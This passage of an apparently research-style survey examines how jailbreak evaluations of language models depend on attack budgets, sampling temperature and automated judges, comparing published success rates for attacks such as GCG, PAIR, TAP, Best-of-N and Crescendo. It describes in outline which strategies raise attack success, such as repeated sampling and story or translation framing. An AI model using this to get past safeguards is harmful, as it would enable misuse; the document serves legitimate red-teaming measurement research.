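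Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker who can't break one company's model may move to another company's weaker one, just as an attacker can choose between open-weight models.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance mostly leaves budget size to developers. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks companies that sign it to give their evaluators adequate time, staff and computing power, and to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic misusers could. It doesn't specify a number of jailbreak attempts or red-teaming hours. Anthropic's compliance framework describes how it meets the code.

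Draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), likewise advises companies to consider the skills and resources of likely attackers when they test safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards* (2025) recommends that a company state what its safeguards are meant to achieve and against whom, gather evidence, explain why that evidence is sufficient and plan how to reassess it after release. Under this approach, a company could choose a budget of 15 attempts, 200 attempts or 1,700 hours, but it would have to explain why that is enough for the attackers it has in mind.

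## Can results obtained under different budgets be compared?

Readers of system cards want to know which model is safer, and readers of research papers want to know which attack is stronger. Often they have only two success rates measured under different budgets, such as 15 attempts and 200. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses ideas from statistics and social science to explain when such a comparison is meaningful.

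Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors care about these figures because they estimate how other patients would do. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing such estimates. First, the quantities being estimated must be comparable. A trial that compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment would fail this condition, however many patients took part. Second, each measurement must be valid, meaning it captures the quantity it is supposed to.

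An attack success rate (ASR) estimates how often an attack would succeed on a certain kind of request, given a definition of harm and limits on the attacker. Papers usually report the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, not the share of attempts that succeed, so the number of attempts allowed per request is part of the ASR's definition. ASR after one attempt and ASR after 100 are therefore different quantities, as are two-year and three-year survival rates.

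### 392 chances against one

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request alone and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. Its designers reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective. For each request, they sampled eight answers with each of 49 settings, for a total of 392. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking answer, and the judge assessed that one. GCG ran for 500 steps and then produced a single answer.

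If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent answers succeeds 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would sample one answer for each of 392 of the suffixes that GCG builds as it runs.

They also reran the experiment to test whether the settings themselves made the models more vulnerable. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance. Much of the apparent effect of the settings therefore came from sampling many times.

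Sending an unaltered request many times can work about as well as an elaborate attack. An earlier study compared 17 attacks on 160 requests, and gave each attack about 50 tries but the unaltered requests only one. On Llama 2 7B, the best attack had a success rate of 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once.

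That figure calls for some caution because they themselves show that many of the 160 requests are harmless. One is for tips on using adult dating apps. They judge that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) also repeated plain requests to Llama 2 7B. Luo and Han tested 19 attacks and 15 defences and included plain requests as a baseline.

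| Test | Requests | Temperature | Answers per request | Judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | 160 from the earlier study | 2.0 | 50 | Similar to the earlier study's | 83% |
| *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* | 50 from AdvBench | 0.8 | 100 | Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* | The same 50 | 0.8 | 100 | Qwen3 with written criteria | 50% |
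| Luo and Han | 100 from JailbreakBench | 1.0 | 80 | *HarmBench* judge | 9% |

The attack and the model are the same in every row, and the budgets differ by no more than a factor of two. The results still range from 9% to 100%, and the smallest budget didn't give the lowest rate. The choice of requests, temperature and judge made more difference here than the number of tries.

### The same number of target calls

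He et al. try to make results comparable with a protocol called Fair-ASR, which gives every attack the same number of target calls. They chose this unit partly because every black-box attack has to call the target, while only some use an attacker's model or a judge. Their other reasons, given earlier, are that providers restrict access and that outsiders can't calculate the FLOPs of closed models. Refusals, blocked answers and calls made during a warm-up phase count towards the limit, and a batch of ten answers counts as ten calls.

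They tested 11 attacks, including three sets of hand-written templates, Best-of-N, and seven attacks that use a language model. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP reached 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, but after 100 calls Best-of-N was ahead with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. The next table gives results on JailbreakBench, averaged over five target models. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and wraps it in a scenario such as a piece of code.

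| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

PAIR scores higher than Best-of-N at five calls but 24 points lower at 100, so a paper that reported only one of these budgets would rank the two attacks according to which it chose. Neither budget is right in general, so He and colleagues publish the whole curve.

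The order also depends on the target. On GPT-4o, TAP still led Best-of-N by 85.0% to 54.5% after 100 *HarmBench* calls per request. Some gaps are small, such as Best-of-N's lead on Llama 3.1 8B after 100 calls, which amounts to nine requests out of 200. He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times to check how much the curves depend on which requests were chosen. The general shape held, but some of the intervals overlapped, and the check doesn't cover how much the results would change if someone ran the attacks again.

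Equal limits can also change how the attacks run. PAIR's designers kept its streams short to avoid repetition, but He and colleagues list it with up to 100 iterations, each building on the target's previous answer. That may be one reason its success rate grew so slowly after ten calls. A fair comparison would let each attack arrange its 100 calls however works best for it.

Results also depend on which model the attacker uses. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B, PAIR's average on JailbreakBench after 100 calls rose from 54.4% to 62.6%, even though the number of target calls stayed the same.

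A budget counted in target calls leaves out tokens, prices and the work of writing templates. It therefore favours attacks such as CodeAttack, in which one ready-made template succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B with a single call each. He et al. also leave out multi-turn attacks.

### Less searching and stricter judging

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 *HarmBench* requests, first with settings close to the original papers' and up to 50 interactions per request, then with at most ten. An interaction is one exchange with the target, including judging the answer and choosing what to do next.

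The original attacks use different judges to define success, so Zhang and colleagues also counted how many answers three judges all accepted as harmful. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

| Attack | 50 interactions, own judge | 10 interactions, own judge | 50 interactions, all three judges | 10 interactions, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
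| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rises from last place in the first column to second in the final column, while Foot-in-the-Door falls from second place to last. Matching only the number of interactions would still have put Foot-in-the-Door first.

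The smaller budget reduced the number of strategies as well as the number of interactions. X-Teaming normally plans ten strategies and starts again with a new one when the first fails, but in the limited test it had only one. ActorBreaker similarly went from five plans to one. The fall in X-Teaming's success rate from 56.6% to 31.8% therefore reflects both fewer interactions and no chance to try another strategy. Crescendo has only one strategy, so the smaller budget restricted it less.

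The amount of access in one interaction also varies somewhat between attacks. Chain of Attack compares the target's answer with the one the target gives without the earlier conversation. This takes an extra call, so ten interactions may use more than ten target calls.

Small differences in the table mean little, since each of the 159 requests accounts for 0.6 percentage points. On GPT-4o, Crescendo scored 79.3% with the smaller budget and 74.2% with the larger one, a difference that is probably due to chance.

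The drop under three judges shows how much the result depends on the judge, but the lower figure isn't necessarily the true one. If three judges each recognised 85% of harmful answers and erred independently, all three would recognise only 61% of them. The attacks also relied on their own judges to determine when they had succeeded. Foot-in-the-Door may have stopped at an answer that its lenient judge accepted, when a few more turns would have produced one that the other judges accepted too. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the attack with the stricter judges deciding when it stops, not just regrade the old answers.

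All three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions, so knowing that two papers both used GPT-4o as the judge isn't enough to compare their results.

### How judges distort a comparison

Let α be the true share of requests on which an attack succeeds with one answer each. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, the expected measured rate is

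ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge with the same accuracy on two models can still make one look safer. Suppose that attacks on both models really succeed half the time and that the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. On the first model, it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the measured ASR is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured ASR is 46%, a 14-point gap that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

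Changing the judge has also reversed the order of two models in published results. Chouldechova and colleagues point to tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on a GPT model gave 64% and 36%.

Readers can't correct for this by assuming that one judge is always stricter than another. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a fine-tuned classifier and 2.7% according to Qwen3. Many of the answers counted as successes simply translated the request back into English. For DeepInception, which puts the request in a science-fiction story, the success rate was 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according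 to Qwen3.

Larger budgets make the problem worse because each try is another chance for a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, some from Best-of-N runs of up to 10,000 tries. People rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper's text gives 22% as the harmless share, which contradicts its counts.) An attack with 10,000 tries and one with a single try may therefore differ in how often the judge is wrong as well as in how often the attack works.

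The same paper corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. With a measured success rate of 90% and a precision of 50%, the corrected rate is 45%. This works if the judge flags one answer per request. If it flags several, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher than 50%, so the corrected rate is too low.

### Which results can be converted

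A success curve lets readers compare an attack's results with those from a smaller budget. If a paper shows how many requests an attack had broken after each call up to 100, readers can look up the result after 20 calls and compare it with a test that stopped there. A log of the call on which each request first succeeded contains the same information. The comparison also works for adaptive attacks if the attack would have made the same first 20 calls under a limit of 20, which may not be true of an attack that plans around its limit.

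For attacks whose attempts are independent, a count of successes is enough. If c of n attempts at a request succeeded, the best estimate of the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two successes in 100 attempts, the estimate for ten attempts is about 19%. Averaging over requests gives ASR@10. Going the other way, from a small budget to a larger one, takes a forecasting method such as SABER and the assumptions that come with it.

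Even without a curve, readers can sometimes compare results from unequal budgets, because ASR@B never falls as B grows. In Luo and Han's tests, SequentialBreak succeeded on an average of 92.5% of requests with 36 calls, and ReNeLLM on 76.2% with 80. For those models, requests and judge, SequentialBreak must therefore have the higher average rate at every limit from 36 to 80 calls. Readers can't rank Generation Exploitation and GCG this way, because the attack with more chances also had the higher rate.

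Other conversions depend on what the researchers kept or on whether the two budgets limit the same thing at all.

| From | To | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| ASR after 100 calls | ASR after 20 calls | A success curve, or a log of first successes |
| ASR after 100 calls | ASR after 10,000 calls | A forecast, with assumptions about how requests differ |
| Target calls | Tokens, FLOPs or dollars | Logged token counts, plus model sizes or prices |
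| One judge's verdicts | Another judge's | The saved answers, and a new run if the judge decided when to stop |
| Suffix length | Fine-tuning steps | No conversion exists |
| Epsilon for embeddings | Target calls | No conversion exists |

A 20-token limit on a suffix restricts what one input may contain, while a limit of 500 fine-tuning steps restricts how an attacker may change the model. Even two limits on fine-tuning steps are hard to compare if batch sizes and learning rates differ. Someone who can only send messages to a chatbot can't exchange suffix tokens for training steps. Researchers could estimate the cost of both attacks in dollars, but that would only compare the expense for people able to carry out both. It wouldn't convert a model's success rate under one attack into its success rate under the other.

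Researchers usually can't make these corrections later unless they logged their experiments in great detail, as Chouldechova and colleagues found. They had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

### One unit or several

Researchers can rank all attacks by converting their budgets to a single unit such as FLOPs or dollars, but they then have to decide how much each resource is worth, which depends on the attacker. He et al. instead report calls to the target model and calls to the attacker's model separately. They consider one attack more efficient than another only if it uses less of one resource and no more of the other.

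By that standard there is often no winner. To break 60% of JailbreakBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed a limit of one target call but made 17.5 calls on average to the attacker's model. PAIR needed a limit of 13 target calls and made 7.1 calls on average to the attacker's model. Since PAIR makes one call to each model per step and stops when it succeeds, it also used about 7.1 target calls on average. ReNeLLM therefore has the lower total if a target call counts as more than about 1.7 calls to the attacker's model. A target call probably counts that much when the target is an expensive commercial model that might ban the attacker, but probably not when it is an 8-billion-parameter model on the attacker's own computer. Readers can work this out for either case only if papers report the two counts separately, not just their total.

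Side-by-side figures are therefore the better default, and researchers can add a total in FLOPs or dollars for a named attacker. The list of resources should still be short, because someone choosing between two defences will struggle if each does better in six of twelve columns.

*TRACE* (2026) also avoids a common unit, but does so with a ratio. It divides the average effort per request by the success rate to get the effort per successful jailbreak, in whatever unit suits the attack. It then divides the result for a defended model by the result for the same model without the defence. The units cancel, so a defence can have one score for an attack measured in calls and another for an attack measured in steps.

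The ratio still depends on the budget. Suppose an attack limited to 50 calls succeeds on 80% of requests against the undefended model, after five calls on average, and on 20% against the defended one, after ten. Failed requests use all 50 calls. The attack then takes 17.5 calls per success without the defence and 210 with it, a ratio of 12. If the limit were 100 calls and the extra calls achieved nothing, the ratio would be almost 14, although neither model had changed. A defence that increases the effort 12-fold for one attack may also not increase it at all for another, so scores for different attacks don't combine into a general measure of robustness.

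### Do papers from 2026 match their budgets?

Some results can be compared, at least within a single paper. *Depth, Not Breadth* gives both of its attack variants 100 queries and plots the full curves. Against one defence on Llama 3.1 8B, the code-based variant's success rate rose from 4.7% with one query to 67.0% with 100, while that of the variant that changes characters rose only three percentage points. The same judge scored both variants, so the difference can't be due to extra tries or different scoring.

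Luo and Han match budgets within groups of similar attacks but not between groups. Attacks that reuse suffixes optimised on other models get 15 queries, two groups of template attacks get 5 each, a third gets 36, and attacks that use a language model get 80. They justify having a limit by the cost of queries and the risk of detection, but the particular numbers depend more on the need for each budget to be divisible by the number of variants of every attack in its group. The third group of templates, for example, has attacks with three, six and nine variants, and 36 is divisible by each of those numbers.

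Giving plain requests the same budgets makes the groups easier to compare. Averaged over six models, 22.7% of plain requests succeeded within five tries and 36.8% within 80. On Vicuna, an older model with weak safeguards, 98% succeeded within 80 tries, while the best of the four attacks that used a language model reached 91% with the same budget. On Claude Sonnet 4, plain repetition reached 9% and TAP reached 17%.

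When Luo and Han compare defences, they test each one against the same five attacks with the same budgets. The unequal groups matter less here, because each attack's results against a defence are compared with its results on an undefended model. The judge may still score answers from defended and undefended models differently. It agreed with human labels on 90% of answers from defended models and 82% from undefended ones, though the undefended sample deliberately included experiments with doubtful labels.

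Other researchers have reasons not to match budgets. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reproduces published attacks with their original settings, since a common limit might keep an attack from working as intended. It reports the average number of tokens per query next to each success rate. Keeping the original settings is sensible for checking whether a published result holds up, but it can't show which attack is best. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns about unequal budgets but has them in its own main comparison, where an attack that rewrites prompts generates up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception generates one. The rewriting attack led by 32 points on Vicuna. When the researchers allowed each attack five answers, DeepInception led by 50. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of the change.

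Matching budgets within a paper doesn't make its results comparable with those of other papers. Besides the budgets above, 2026 papers use common limits of 10 and 20 target calls. Even two experiments by the same team may not be comparable. He and colleagues report that TAP succeeded on 56% of JailbreakBench requests against gpt-oss-20b within 100 calls, and elsewhere that it succeeded on 60% within 20. More calls can't lower the success rate of a single run, but the two experiments used different judges.

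### What a paper has to report

Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to define what they are measuring, check that the requests really are harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. Combined with what the other papers found, this suggests that others can reuse a result if the paper gives the following:

- **The claim.** Is the budget a limit on an assumed attacker, or the point at which the researchers stopped searching?
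- **The target.** This includes the exact model version, the temperature, the system prompt, the maximum answer length and any filters.
- **The requests.** A published list is best, because two samples from the same benchmark can differ in difficulty.
- **The unit.** Readers need to know whether refusals, blocked answers, warm-up calls and each turn of a conversation count towards the limit.
- **The success rule.** One harmful answer may be enough, or every attempt may have to succeed. If a scoring model first picks the best answer, the paper should say so.
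- **The whole curve.** A single final rate can't show how an attack would do with fewer attempts. The paper should also state when an attack stops early and how it divides its attempts into separate searches.
- **Each resource separately.** For most black-box attacks, these are target calls, calls to other models, and tokens. For white-box attacks and fine-tuning, they include optimisation steps, batch size and the number of runs. The paper should name the attacker's model and give the hours people spent on writing prompts.
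- **The judge.** Its model, instructions and threshold all affect the result, and so do its error rates on a sample of human-labelled answers from each attack.
- **A plain baseline.** The unaltered requests should get as many attempts as the attack, at the same temperature and with the same judge.
- **The uncertainty.** Repeated runs show how much of a gap is due to chance, which resampling the requests alone can't do.

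A log with one line per attempt would cover several of these items. Researchers may not want to publish harmful answers, and Luo and Han don't release theirs. Researchers can still publish the verdict, the token counts and the order of the attempts, which is enough to recalculate a success rate for any smaller budget. To apply a new judge, others would need the answers.
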